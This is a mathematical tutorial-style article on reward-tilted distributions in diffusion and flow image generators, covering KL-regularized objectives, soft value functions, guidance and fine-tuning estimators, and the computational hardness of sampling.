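# Reward-Tilted Distributions as the Common Target of Image Generator Alignment

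## What is a reward-tilted distribution?

A reward-tilted distribution is formed by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the exponential of its reward, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to one. For an image generator, the outcomes are the images it can produce for a given prompt. The reward is a number that rates each image, for instance by how much people would like it or whether it contains the requested objects. Tilting makes high-reward images more probable and low-reward images less so, but the generator's original probabilities, which reflect how plausible each image is, remain a factor in the formula. The tutorial *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats this distribution as the common target of methods that steer a pretrained model while it generates.

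Write p for the base distribution, meaning the images that the pretrained generator produces for the prompt, r(x) for the reward of image x, and β for a positive number, the temperature. The tilted distribution is

p*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z, the normalizer, is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over images drawn from p.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most current text-to-image systems are diffusion models. Training adds increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to real images until nothing recognizable remains. At noise level t the image is x_t = a_t x_0 + σ_t ε, where x_0 is the clean image, ε is pure noise, and a_t and σ_t set how much of each is present. A neural network learns to predict the clean image from the noisy image, the noise level and the prompt. Many clean images could produce the same noisy one, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average,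 E[x_0 | x_t].

This average determines the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. The score equals (a_t E[x_0 | x_t] − x_t)/σ_t². This formula is called Tweedie's identity, and *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) gives a short proof. The score points from a noisy image toward more probable ones nearby, so a network that can denoise an image also provides the direction in which to move it.

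Generation runs the noising backward. The sampler draws a starting noise x_T, then repeatedly calls the network and takes a small step toward less noise. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 such steps. The overall layout emerges first and fine detail last. Many recent generators use flow matching, in which the network outputs a velocity for the noisy image. McAllister and colleagues describe flow matching as another parameterization of the same process. The theory of tilting is the same for both.

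Samplers come in two kinds. A stochastic sampler follows the score and adds a little fresh noise at every step. A deterministic sampler applies only half of the score term and adds no noise after the start. With an exact score, as Lu shows, both pass through the same distribution at every noise level, although individual images take different paths. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, note that stochastic samplers may give more varied images in practice but usually need more steps. Under a deterministic sampler the finished image is simply a function of the starting noise and the prompt, which is how *FlowOpt* (2025) writes it. (The function usually works in a compressed latent space, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.)

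The network takes the prompt as an extra input at each step, so each prompt has its own base distribution, Z and tilted distribution. The formulas here are for one fixed prompt, which is omitted from the notation.

### Rewards and distance from the base

Developers have vague goals for a generator, such as more beautiful images, better composition and closer attention to the prompt. McAllister and colleagues point out that nobody can write this "true reward" down as a formula, so developers optimize proxies. The most common proxy is a network trained on human comparisons. Annotators see two images for one prompt and choose one, and training fits the network's scores r so that the probability of choosing image A over image B is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). This is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard choice according to *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*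 (2026). The reward model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) learned from about 5 million pairs of votes on images from more than 100 generators. It captures general appeal but does not explicitly check whether the image follows the prompt, so its developers add separate scores for requested content and for unwanted additions.

Distance from the base needs a measure too, and the usual one is the KL divergence. For a candidate distribution q,

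KL(q, p) = the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images x drawn from q.

KL(q, p) is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q produces images that p never produces. KL(q, p) and KL(p, q) generally differ. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a generator always returned the same image, and p gave that image probability 0.05, the generator's KL divergence from the base would be log(1/0.05), or about 3 nats.

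### The objective and its solution

The tilted distribution is the answer to an optimization problem. Suppose one wants a distribution q with high average reward and charges it β for every nat of departure from the base:

J(q) = E_q[r] − β KL(q, p).

To find the best q, take logarithms in the definition of p* and solve for the reward: r(x) = β log(p*(x)/p(x)) + β log Z. Put this into J. The average reward becomes β E_q[log(p*/p)] + β log Z, the penalty is β E_q[log(q/p)], and p cancels from the difference of the logarithms. What remains is

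J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q, p*).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only at q = p*, so p* is the unique maximizer and the maximum is β log Z. The same logarithm of an average, taken over the clean images that a partly denoised image could become, is the soft value function. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) requires that Z be finite and positive and that the expectations and divergences involved be finite. Z is always finite when rewards are bounded.

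The identity also shows that any other distribution q falls short of the best value by exactly β KL(q, p*), which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls the regret of q. Training with this objective is therefore the same task as matching p*. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) show in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* that replacing the KL term in the objective with a transport distance leads to a different target, which moves images instead of reweighting them.

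One might object that a penalty of β per nat is an arbitrary way to express "stay close". *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) gives an answer that does not start from a penalty. Fix the average reward one wants, somewhere between the base's average and the highest reward available. Among all distributions that reach it, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base is a tilt. The proof rests on the equation

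KL(q, p) − KL(p*, p) = KL(q, p*) + (E_q[r] − E_p*[r])/β.

If q's expected reward is at least as high as that of p*, both terms on the right are at least zero, so q cannot be closer to the base than p* is.

### What the temperature does

When β is large, exp(r(x)/β) is close to 1 for every image, so p* is close to p. As β shrinks, the average reward under p* never falls, because its slope with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward under p*, which cannot be negative. As β approaches zero, p* concentrates on the highest-reward images that the base can produce. An image with zero probability under the base has zero probability under every tilt, however high its reward.

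The effect on any two images is easy to state, because Z cancels from their ratio:

log(p*(A)/p*(B)) = log(p(A)/p(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

Tilting changes the log-odds between two images only by their reward difference divided by β. Adding a constant to all rewards therefore leaves the distribution unchanged. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β, so the temperature β means little unless the reward model's scale is also known. With a Bradley–Terry reward and β = 1, if the model predicts that people choose image A over image B three times out of four, the tilt triples the odds of A against B.

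Reward tilting has two awkward consequences. *GARDO* (2025) derives for image models that if the proxy reward ranks a worse image above a better one of equal base probability, the exact target makes the worse image more likely. Tilting also leaves the relative probabilities of images with equal reward unchanged. If a base model draws a red car nine times as often as a blue one, and the reward doesn't depend on color, the ratio stays nine to one at every β.

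### Three images

Suppose the generator can produce only three images for a prompt. Image A has base probability 0.70 and reward 0, image B has probability 0.25 and reward 1, and image C has probability 0.05 and reward 2. At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, e and e², or about 1, 2.72 and 7.39. At β = 0.25, they are 1, e⁴ and e⁸, or about 1, 55 and 2,981.

| | Base | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
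| Image A (reward 0) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Image B (reward 1) | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Image C (reward 2) | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Average reward | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.91 |
| KL from the base, in nats | 0 | 0.25 | 2.54 |

At β = 1, the average reward more than doubles and all three images remain common. A cruder way to reach the same average is to return C 28 percent of the time and sample from the base distribution otherwise. The KL divergence from the base is then 0.36 nats, compared with 0.25 for the tilted distribution.

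The objective J penalizes a generator that only ever returns C much more at β = 1 than at β = 0.25. At β = 1 this generator scores about −1.00, compared with 0.56 for the tilted distribution and 0.35 for the untouched base. At β = 0.25 it scores 1.25 and the tilted distribution scores 1.27. This difference is so small that a training procedure with ordinary amounts of error could easily end at either the tilted distribution or a generator with no variety.

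### Normally distributed rewards

A real generator has too many images to list, but their rewards are often roughly normal. Suppose that rewards under the base are normal with mean m and standard deviation s. Tilting adds r/β to the exponent −(r − m)²/(2s²), and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation s and mean m + s²/β. The KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the base is KL(p*, p) = E_p*[r]/β − log Z = s²/(2β²) nats.

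With s = 1, a temperature of 1 raises the mean reward by one standard deviation, at a KL divergence of half a nat from the base distribution. A temperature of 0.25 raises it by four standard deviations, at a divergence of 8 nats, and only about one base image in 30,000 scores that well. The normal approximation must fail at some lower temperature, because it allows arbitrarily high rewards, while the images a generator can produce have a maximum reward.

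Together, the two formulas imply that the gain in average reward is s times the square root of twice the KL divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites a similar pattern in language model training, where average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and lists it among the facts its theory did not yet explain. The normal case reproduces this pattern if the model stays close to some tilt of its base throughout training, which is an empirical question.

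### Where the idea came from

The objective came to image generation from work on text. In the late 2010s, researchers who fine-tuned sequence models with reinforcement learning added a KL penalty to keep the output fluent, and called the method conservative fine-tuning or KL-control. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adopted the same penalty. Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty turns reward maximization into Bayesian inference, with p as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence, and p* as the posterior. The idea belongs to an older framework, control as inference, which infers good decisions from a probability model.

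Ordinary conditioning is a special case of reward tilting. Uehara and colleagues show that if the reward is the log-probability a classifier gives to label y for image x, and β = 1, then by Bayes' rule p* is the distribution of images given y.

The Bayesian view also separates choosing the target, which means choosing r and β, from finding a procedure that samples from it. Reinforcement learning tends to combine these two decisions. Even a perfect sampler returns poor images if the reward model is poor, and a good reward model is of limited use if the sampler draws from a different distribution.

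### Exact, asymptotically exact and collapsing methods

Judged as samplers, with the base and the reward taken as they stand, methods can end in one of three places.

An **exact** method returns images distributed as p* after a finite amount of work. Rejection sampling is exact when the highest possible reward, r_max, is known. It draws an image x from the base and keeps it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), repeating until it keeps one. In the three-image example, it keeps about one draw in four at β = 1 and one in 18 at β = 0.25.

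An **asymptotically exact** method has some error at any finite budget, but the error goes to zero as a stated resource grows, such as the number of candidates, steps or training updates. Lu describes the simplest case, which generates N images from the base, weights each by exp(r(x)/β), and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. The distribution of the result converges to p* as N grows, but the error can still be large at practical values of N. With ten candidates, image C appears in only 40 percent of runs, so the method can return it at most 40 percent of the time, while β = 0.25 requires 91 percent.

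A **collapsing** method loses clusters of images that p* would keep, and more computation makes the loss worse or leaves it in place. The plainest case is maximizing the reward with no penalty, which puts all probability on the highest-reward images at the optimum. Korbak and colleagues stress that this holds even with a flawless reward and perfect exploration. A penalty does not always prevent collapse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies language models with pass-or-fail rewards, considers a model family that cannot represent the target exactly. When β is small, the ranking of two imperfect candidates depends almost entirely on their average reward and hardly at all on their closeness to the base model. The paper makes the qualitative prediction that optimization then tends toward a narrow, high-scoring model.

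Low variety in a method's samples doesn't prove that the method has collapsed, because the target may itself be narrow. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows that common settings in language-model training, including weak regularization, tend to specify targets with a single mode. An exact sampler at β = 0.25 returns image C nine times out of ten, and only a different β or a different reward would make its output more varied.

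## What must a perfect sampler know at each step?

Rejection sampling looks at the reward only once an image is finished, and it discards most of its work. A sampler that steers has to act earlier, while the image is still partly noise. The reward model is little help there, because it learned to score clean images. The sampler needs a measure of how good the clean images are that the current noisy one could still become. For the tilted distribution this measure has an exact form, the soft value function:

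V_t(x_t) = β log E[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t].

The average is over the base's posterior p(x_0 | x_t), the distribution of clean images that could have produced x_t when noised. At t = 0, x_t is the clean image, so V_0 is the reward. At t = T, the noisy image carries no information about the clean one, so V_T is the constant β log Z, which is also the maximum of the objective J.

Suppose a noisy image has probability q of becoming a clean image with reward 2, and otherwise becomes one with reward 0. Then V_t = β log(1 − q + q exp(2/β)).

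| Chance q of the better image | Average reward | V_t at β = 1 | V_t at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.83 |
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 1.99 |

V_t stays near the average reward when β is large and moves toward the highest reward still reachable as β shrinks. At β = 0.25, even a 5 percent chance of the better image gives a V_t of 1.25.

### From the value function to the sampler

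Adding noise to the tilted distribution gives the distribution that a perfect sampler must pass through at noise level t. By Bayes' rule, p(x_t | x_0) p(x_0) equals p_t(x_t) p(x_0 | x_t), where p_t is the noised base. Therefore

p*_t(x_t) = (1/Z) ∫ p(x_t | x_0) p(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/β) dx_0
= p_t(x_t) E[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t] / Z
= p_t(x_t) exp(V_t(x_t)/β) / Z.

The noised target is again a tilt of the noised base, with V_t in place of the reward and the same Z at every noise level. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes Z:

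∇ log p*_t(x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇V_t(x_t)/β.

The pretrained network supplies the base score, so the sampler needs only the gradient of V_t in addition. With the exact gradient, it could sample from p* with or without fresh noise at each step, apart from the error caused by taking finite steps.

Tweedie's identity holds for the tilted distribution as well as for the base, and subtracting one version from the other shows what this gradient is made of:

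∇V_t(x_t)/β = a_t (E*[x_0 | x_t] − E[x_0 | x_t]) / σ_t².

E* is the average of the clean images that x_t could become, after reweighting each by exp(r/β). A perfect steered sampler moves toward E*, while an ordinary sampler moves toward the average without this reweighting. In the two-outcome case with q = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the better image makes up 5 percent of the ordinary average and 99 percent of E*.

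The value function also obeys a backward recursion. For any lower noise level s,

V_t(x_t) = β log E[exp(V_s(x_s)/β) | x_t].

The proof averages exp(r/β) in two stages, first over the clean images given x_s and then over x_s given x_t. In reinforcement learning this relation is the soft Bellman equation, and tree-search samplers can use it to pass values back from finished images. It also fixes the probabilities of the perfect sampler's individual steps:

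p*(x_s | x_t) = p(x_s | x_t) exp((V_s(x_s) − V_t(x_t))/β).

Suppose x_t leads with equal probability to two less noisy images, one with q = 0.95 and the other with q = 0.05. At β = 0.25, their values are 1.99 and 1.25. The recursion then gives x_t a value of 1.83, which matches the table's entry for q = 0.5. The perfect sampler moves to the first image 95 percent of the time.

In probability theory, exp(V_t/β) is called the Doob h-function, and multiplying each transition by a ratio of h-functions is called Doob's h-transform. Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) start from this transform in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*. They point out that samplers with the same distribution at every noise level can still continue differently from a given x_t, and that only one noise schedule makes the continuations follow the posterior p(x_0 | x_t). A deterministic sampler has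 a single continuation from each x_t, so running it to the end and scoring the result does not give V_t.

### Scoring the predicted image

The estimate that takes the least compute is the reward of the network's predicted clean image, r(E[x_0 | x_t]). This plug-in estimate replaces the average reward of the possible clean images with the reward of their average. If half of the possible images have a dog on the left and half have it on the right, the average has two faint dogs, and its reward may differ from that of every image the sampler could produce.

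The other substitution drops the exponential, which causes an error even when the reward is linear and the first problem disappears. The plug-in estimate is then the average reward, which is never above V_t. At q = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the average is 0.10, while the true value is 1.25. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives an expansion in which the gap, for large β, is roughly the variance of the reward given x_t, divided by 2β. At q = 0.5 and β = 1, this approximation gives V_t = 1.5, close to the true 1.43. With the same q and β = 0.25, it gives 3, which is higher than either reward, so the expansion is unreliable for strong tilts.

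Guidance depends on how the value changes from one noisy image to the next, so errors in the value's slope matter more than errors in its level. With a linear reward, the plug-in estimate has a slope of 2 per unit of q everywhere. At β = 0.25, the true slope is about 5 at q = 0.05, 0.5 at q = 0.5 and 0.26 at q = 0.95. The plug-in gradient is therefore too weak when the better image is unlikely, and four to eight times too strong once it is likely. Both errors are worst at high noise, when the sampler determines the layout, and fade toward the end of sampling, when x_t leaves little doubt about the finished image.

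### Averaging over completions

A direct estimate draws K clean images from the posterior and computes

V_t(x_t) ≈ β log[(1/K) Σ_k exp(r(x_0^k)/β)].

The estimate converges to V_t as K grows, but with small K it can miss rare good outcomes. At q = 0.05, four completions all have reward 0 in 81 percent of cases, and the estimate is then 0 at every temperature.

The sampler can get a gradient from the same completions in two ways. If the reward is differentiable, it can differentiate the estimate with respect to x_t, which amounts to averaging the completions' reward gradients with weights proportional to exp(r/β). If the reward is a black box, such as an object counter, it can compute the reward-weighted average image and insert it in the formula for ∇V_t above. Potaptchik and colleagues give both estimators and note that the first needs completions that are differentiable in x_t. If the completions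 come from a long simulated run, backpropagating through it takes a prohibitive amount of memory.

Computing time is the other obstacle. A 40-step sampler that simulates four completions before each step makes about 3,300 network calls per image on top of the 40 it needs without steering.

### Fast completion maps

Several recent methods reduce the computation needed for completions. GLASS flows, a 2025 method that Potaptchik and colleagues build on, need no retraining. For a fixed x_t, an inner run starts from fresh noise and ends at a sample from p(x_0 | x_t). At each moment of that run, x_t and the inner state are two noisy views of the same clean image. A suitable weighted sum of the two carries as much information about that image as one less noisy view, so the pretrained network can denoise the sum, and a linear formula turns its output into the velocity of the inner run. Each completion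 still takes several network calls.

Meta Flow Maps replace the inner run with one network call. The network takes x_t, the noise level and fresh noise, and returns a clean image. New noise gives another draw from the same posterior. An ordinary one-step generator cannot do this, because it maps each x_t to a single image. To train the map from data, Potaptchik and colleagues add noise to the same clean image twice, independently. One noisy copy is the context x_t, and the other is the inner state, whose velocity the network learns. A consistency loss makes one long jump agree with many short ones. If a pretrained generator is available, the GLASS formula can supply the velocities instead.

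In experiments on ImageNet, a single-particle steered run of this kind scored higher on several rewards than the best of 1,000 ordinary samples, using a fraction of the compute. The base map was conditioned only on ImageNet's class labels, so when Potaptchik and colleagues steered it with a text-based preference reward, all agreement with the prompt came from steering. Their samples also show that drawing several completions is more useful from a very noisy image, where the four completions differ visibly, than from a less noisy one, where they are nearly identical.

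*Diamond Maps* (2026) uses the same kind of one-step posterior sampler and proves that the estimates of V_t and its gradient are consistent, meaning that they converge to the true values as the number of completions grows. A variant converts an existing deterministic one-step map into a consistent value estimator, according to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026). These guarantees assume a perfect map. Drawing more completions reduces the sampling error but not the map's training error.

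### Learning the value directly

A network can also learn to predict the value from x_t. Earlier value networks were trained on far less data than large reward models and generalized worse. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* avoids training from scratch by connecting the early layers of a frozen diffusion model, which can process noisy images, to the later layers of a pretrained reward model, which can score them.

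The two networks must be joined at layers that represent images in compatible ways. For each candidate pair of layers, the method takes 200 images and fits a linear map from the diffusion features of the noisy version to the reward model's features of the clean version. This is a least-squares problem with a closed-form solution, so searching many pairs takes little compute. The method joins the networks at the pair with the smallest error. A short round of training then adjusts the connecting layer and the reward layers to predict, from the noisy image, the score that the original reward model gives the clean one. No human labels are necessary. The whole procedure takes about 10 hours on one GPU when joining the image-text model CLIP to the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 512 × 512 pixels.

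Accuracy falls slowly as noise increases. The reward model HPSv3 matches human choices on 85.5 percent of image pairs in the HPDv2 benchmark. Its stitched version reaches 84.5 percent on images that are half noise and 75.7 percent at 90 percent noise. Because the value network works on the generator's compressed latents, guidance no longer has to backpropagate through the denoiser and the image decoder. With an aesthetic reward, avoiding this backpropagation cut the time per guided image from 54.2 to 14.7 seconds, and the aesthetic score rose from 5.73 to 5.87.

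The stitched network learns the average reward E[r | x_t], the second column of the table above, rather than the soft value, because the average minimizes squared error against r(x_0). The paper uses this target because training was more stable, and argues that it matches the soft value to leading order when rewards are small relative to β. A network could learn exp(V_t/β) by regressing on exp(r/β), but at β = 0.25 the training targets for the two outcomes in the example would be 1 and 2,981, and rare images would dominate the loss.

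The training images also differ from the ones that V_t depends on, which are those the generator would make for one particular prompt. The network is instead trained on photography and preference datasets, with an empty prompt given to the diffusion layers, so it averages over a general pool of images. Stitching removes the blurred-average problem and much of the computation, but a sampler that used a perfect stitched model would still miss the tilted distribution, and the error would be larger at small β.

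### Fine-tuning as regression on the value gradient

Fine-tuning needs the same gradient, since the score of a perfectly fine-tuned model would be the base score plus ∇V_t/β. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many training methods already regress toward an estimate of that sum, although their inventors derived them in quite different ways. The common loss is

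L(θ) = E[C_1(t) (‖s_θ − (s_base + Ψ_t)‖² + C_2(t) ‖s_θ − s_old‖²)].

Here s_θ is the score of the model being trained, s_old is the score of its previous version, and C_1 and C_2 are weights. The guidance Ψ_t is the method's estimate of ∇V_t/β, multiplied by a factor γ(t) that often varies with the noise level. The C_2 term only limits how far one update can move the model.

| Method | Source of the guidance Ψ_t |
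|---|---|
| ReFL | Reward gradient at the one-step predicted image |
| DRaFT | Gradient of the final reward, backpropagated through the sampling steps |
| Adjoint Matching | Gradient of the final reward, carried back by a separate differential equation |
| DDPO, Flow-GRPO | Final reward times the random noise added at the step |
| TempFlow-GRPO | As for Flow-GRPO, averaged over several continuations of one noisy image |

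The reinforcement learning methods DDPO and Flow-GRPO match this form only after a first-order approximation, but the error is small because they allow only tiny changes per update.

The first three methods in the table use first-order estimators, which need the reward's gradient, while the others use zeroth-order estimators, which need only its value. Zeroth-order estimators work because of Stein's identity, E[h(ε)ε] = E[∇h(ε)] for standard normal noise ε. If the final reward changes by c for each unit of noise added at some step, then reward times noise averages to the slope c. The sampler can therefore estimate this slope by adding random noise, finishing the image and recording the reward.

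The two kinds of estimator fail at opposite ends of sampling. First-order estimators that use a predicted image have low variance, but they have the plug-in bias and are very inaccurate at high noise. Backpropagating from the finished image through every step would remove that bias but require a prohibitive amount of memory. Zeroth-order estimators that use complete runs avoid the bias but become very noisy near the end of sampling. The noise added at late steps is small, so its effect on the reward is hard to detect, and the estimator has to scale up that weak signal.

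Lee and colleagues measured these errors in a two-dimensional problem with three clusters and a linear reward, where they could compute the true gradient. The one-step first-order estimate was severely biased at high noise, and blurred averages could not have caused this because the reward was linear. The unbiased zeroth-order estimate needed many more samples. With few samples, stopping the run early and scoring a predicted image was sometimes more accurate than finishing the run, because the prediction averages out some of the randomness. Subtracting the mean reward reduced the error without requiring more samples.

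### Spending compute where the estimate is useful

This analysis led Lee and colleagues to a version of TempFlow-GRPO that uses less compute. The original method runs six continuations at every training step of the sampling process, then scales down the unreliable late updates. For GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain the requested objects in the right number, color and position, Lee and colleagues instead used 6, 6, 8 and 10 continuations at the four noisiest steps and none afterward, because the content of an image takes shape at high noise. They also changed the weighting and clipping of updates.

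Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 0.63 to 0.97 on GenEval, matching the reported TempFlow-GRPO result with about a fifth of the estimated training compute. That estimate is approximate because Lee and colleagues left out the time spent computing GenEval scores and read the baseline's training curve off a published figure. PickScore, a measure of general human preference, fell from 22.67 to 22.28. For an aesthetic reward, the best allocation was nearly the reverse, with more continuations at later steps but none at the last, which was too noisy.

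Lee and colleagues found that two existing first-order methods were biased at high noise, and that this had been hidden because the methods gave those steps little weight and were tested mostly on aesthetic rewards. Both methods include a small network meant to correct the plug-in error, but its output stayed close to zero. Reward rose considerably faster when they used the reward gradient at the finished image and gave the high-noise steps more weight. This gradient is still an approximation, because it ignores how a change in the noisy image alters the finished one.

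### Why a shared form does not mean a shared endpoint

DiffusionNFT is a reinforcement learning method that adds noise to finished images and regresses on them with reward-dependent weights. It is closely related to the common loss but does not reduce exactly to it. The framework also leaves out methods that learn from a fixed set of image preferences, such as Diffusion-DPO.

Even the methods that fit can end at different distributions. A sufficiently flexible network that minimizes the loss learns the base score plus the average of Ψ_t at each noisy image. Any positive weight C_1 gives the same solution, and the C_2 term vanishes once the model stops changing. The network therefore learns the score of the reward-tilted distribution only if Ψ_t averages to ∇V_t/β at every noise level, and for most methods it does not.

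ReFL keeps the plug-in bias. DRaFT-K, the practical form of DRaFT, backpropagates through only the last K steps, so its guidance is zero at all earlier steps, where the tilted distribution may require a different layout. In Adjoint Matching, the guidance is multiplied by an extra factor that equals 1 only under the memoryless noise schedule, which adds enough noise to make the final image independent of the starting noise. At half that noise variance, the factor is two-thirds. Policy-gradient methods such as DDPO can also run at β = 0, which removes the base score from the update and leaves only the push toward reward.

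Policy-gradient methods have a further problem even with β above zero and unlimited samples. Lee and colleagues show that the usual implementations estimate the gradient of a "hard" value, the expected reward under the optimal sampler, and add the KL penalty separately at each step. The soft value equals that expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base over the remaining steps. In the two-outcome example at β = 0.25, raising q from 0.05 to 0.5 lifts the soft value from 1.25 to 1.83, but the hard value only from 1.99 to 2.00. The hard value barely changes because an optimal sampler nearly always reaches the better image from either starting point. It omits the larger departure from the base that the sampler must make when q is low. Including the later KL penalties in the return would correct the estimator, but Lee and colleagues did not test how much difference this makes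 in practice.

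## Can the tilted distribution be sampled efficiently?

Rejection sampling draws exactly from the tilted distribution, but it needs an average of exp(r_max/β)/Z base images for each one it keeps. If only one base image in 2^d scores well, where d is the number of values that make up an image, the method is too slow to be practical. Complexity theorists call a sampler efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with d and with the required precision. Some rewards allow a shortcut for computing the gradient of the soft value function, which is one way to achieve this efficiency.

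Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, worked out which quadratic rewards allow efficient sampling. They assume that images have bounded size and that the sampler can query the base's exact score at any noisy image and noise level. The formulas below absorb β into the reward, so a large coefficient can mean a steep reward or a low temperature.

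### Linear rewards

Suppose the reward is v·x for some fixed vector v, as when it measures overall brightness. The noised target is then

p*_t(x_t) ∝ ∫ p(x_0) exp(v·x_0 − ‖x_t − a_t x_0‖²/(2σ_t²)) dx_0.

Define a shifted noisy image x_t' = x_t + (σ_t²/a_t) v. Completing the square turns the exponent into

−‖x_t' − a_t x_0‖²/(2σ_t²) + v·x_t/a_t + constant.

Only the first term involves x_0, and its integral against p(x_0) is proportional to the noised base density at x_t'. Therefore p*_t(x_t) ∝ exp(v·x_t/a_t) p_t(x_t'), and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

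∇ log p*_t(x_t) = v/a_t + ∇ log p_t(x_t').

By Tweedie's identity, the tilted model's predicted clean image at x_t equals the base model's prediction at x_t'. The sampler makes one network call per step, the same as without steering, and doesn't need completions or an estimate of V_t.

The trick works because Gaussian noise weights each clean image by the exponential of a linear term and a quadratic term. A linear reward changes the linear term, which has the same effect as observing a different noisy image. *Technical Note on Relating Scores of Tilted Distributions* (McDonald, 2026) extends the formula to rewards of the form v·x − (s/2)‖x‖² with s ≥ 0. The added quadratic term has the same effect as lowering the noise level so that a_t²/σ_t² increases by s. The formula therefore also covers rewards for closeness to a reference image. A penalty on one direction alone would correspond to weaker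 noise in that direction, but a standard diffusion model is trained only on noise of equal strength in all directions.

### Positive quadratic rewards

The reward ½‖Lx‖², where L is a matrix with k rows, depends on k linear features of the image and grows as they move away from zero. If the only feature is brightness relative to mid-gray, this reward favors very dark and very bright images. The Hubbard–Stratonovich transform, an identity from physics, reduces the problem to linear tilts:

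exp(½‖u‖²) = E[exp(u·z)], with z standard normal.

Setting u = Lx and multiplying by p(x) shows that the target is a mixture of linear tilts, one for each z. The sampler draws z, then draws an image from the linear tilt with vector Lᵀz.

The difficult part is drawing z with probability proportional to exp(−½‖z‖²) times the normalizer of that linear tilt. Estimating this normalizer with a plain average over base images could require exponentially many images. Moitra and colleagues instead strengthen the tilt in small steps and estimate each ratio of successive normalizers from samples of the previous tilt. They repeat this over a grid of z values, so the running time is polynomial in d but exponential in k.

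The seemingly simpler method of alternating between drawing x given z and z given x can get stuck. If the base distribution has two opposite clusters, a positive z makes images from the positive cluster likely, and those images make the next z likely to be positive again.

With no limit on k, positive quadratics become hard because a suitable L can encode MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. They remain hard even for samplers whose running time may grow polynomially with the size of the coefficients.

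### Negative quadratic rewards

A negative quadratic reward is higher the closer some feature of the image is to a target value. Sampling from the tilted distribution is intractable even when the reward uses only one feature, by a reduction from PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of integers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

Let w be the list of d integers, and let each coordinate of x be +1 or −1, marking which group the corresponding integer joins. The split is equal when w·x = 0. The base distribution is uniform over all 2^d sign vectors, so its coordinates are independent and its scores are easy to compute. The reward is −(d+5)(w·x)². Every equal split has reward 0, and every other split has reward −(d+5) or less, because w·x is a nonzero integer. If an equal split exists, there are fewer than 2^d unequal splits, each with weight at most exp(−d−5), so the equal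 splits make up at least 99.5 percent of the tilted distribution.

For the integers 1, 2 and 3, the equal split puts 3 in one group and 1 and 2 in the other. The closest unequal splits have w·x = ±2 and reward −32, so they almost never appear.

Suppose an efficient sampler came within a small transport distance of this target. If an equal split exists, rounding each coordinate of a sample to a sign would produce one more than 90 percent of the time. Checking the sum would rule out any wrong answer when there is no equal split. The sampler would therefore solve PARTITION, which is NP-hard, so NP would be contained in BPP. Randomized algorithms could then quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

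The theorem relies on rewards whose coefficients grow exponentially with d, which amounts to an exponentially small temperature. It needs such large coefficients because PARTITION is hard only when the integers are very large. For small integers, a table of reachable sums gives the answer quickly. The theorem therefore does not rule out a sampler whose running time grows polynomially with the coefficients, as the positive-quadratic sampler's does. Moitra and colleagues doubt that such a sampler exists but leave the question open.

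### Convex rewards with few features

In their May 2026 sequel, Moitra and colleagues extend the positive result from quadratics to any convex function f of k linear features, provided f has bounded slope. A convex function lies above all its tangent planes. The sampler takes tangents at m grid points and combines them into

G(u) = 1 + log Σ_i exp(ℓ_i(u)),

where u is the vector of features and ℓ_i is the i-th tangent. G is never below f and never exceeds it by more than 1 + log m. Since exp(G) is a sum of exponentials of linear functions, the tilt by G is a mixture of m linear tilts. The sampler draws an image from this mixture and keeps it with probability exp(f − G), which corrects the difference exactly when the linear tilts are exact. It keeps at least one image in e·m on average.

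The grid needs up to (1 + 4LR)^k points, where L is now the maximum slope of f and R is the largest size of the feature vector. With LR = 5, the bound is 441 points for two features, about 4 million for five and about 17 trillion for ten.

### Moving images instead of reweighting them

Concave rewards, which include the intractable negative quadratics, become easy if the objective measures closeness differently. Replace the KL penalty with κ times the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared distance that samples must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The best distribution then comes from moving each base image y to

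T(y) = the x that maximizes r(x) − κ‖x − y‖².

Transport alignment is a standard convex optimization problem when the reward is concave. It can be intractable when the reward is a convex quadratic, again because MAX-CUT reduces to it. If the reward depends on few features and has bounded slope, a search over those features solves the transport problem, whether the reward is convex, concave or neither.

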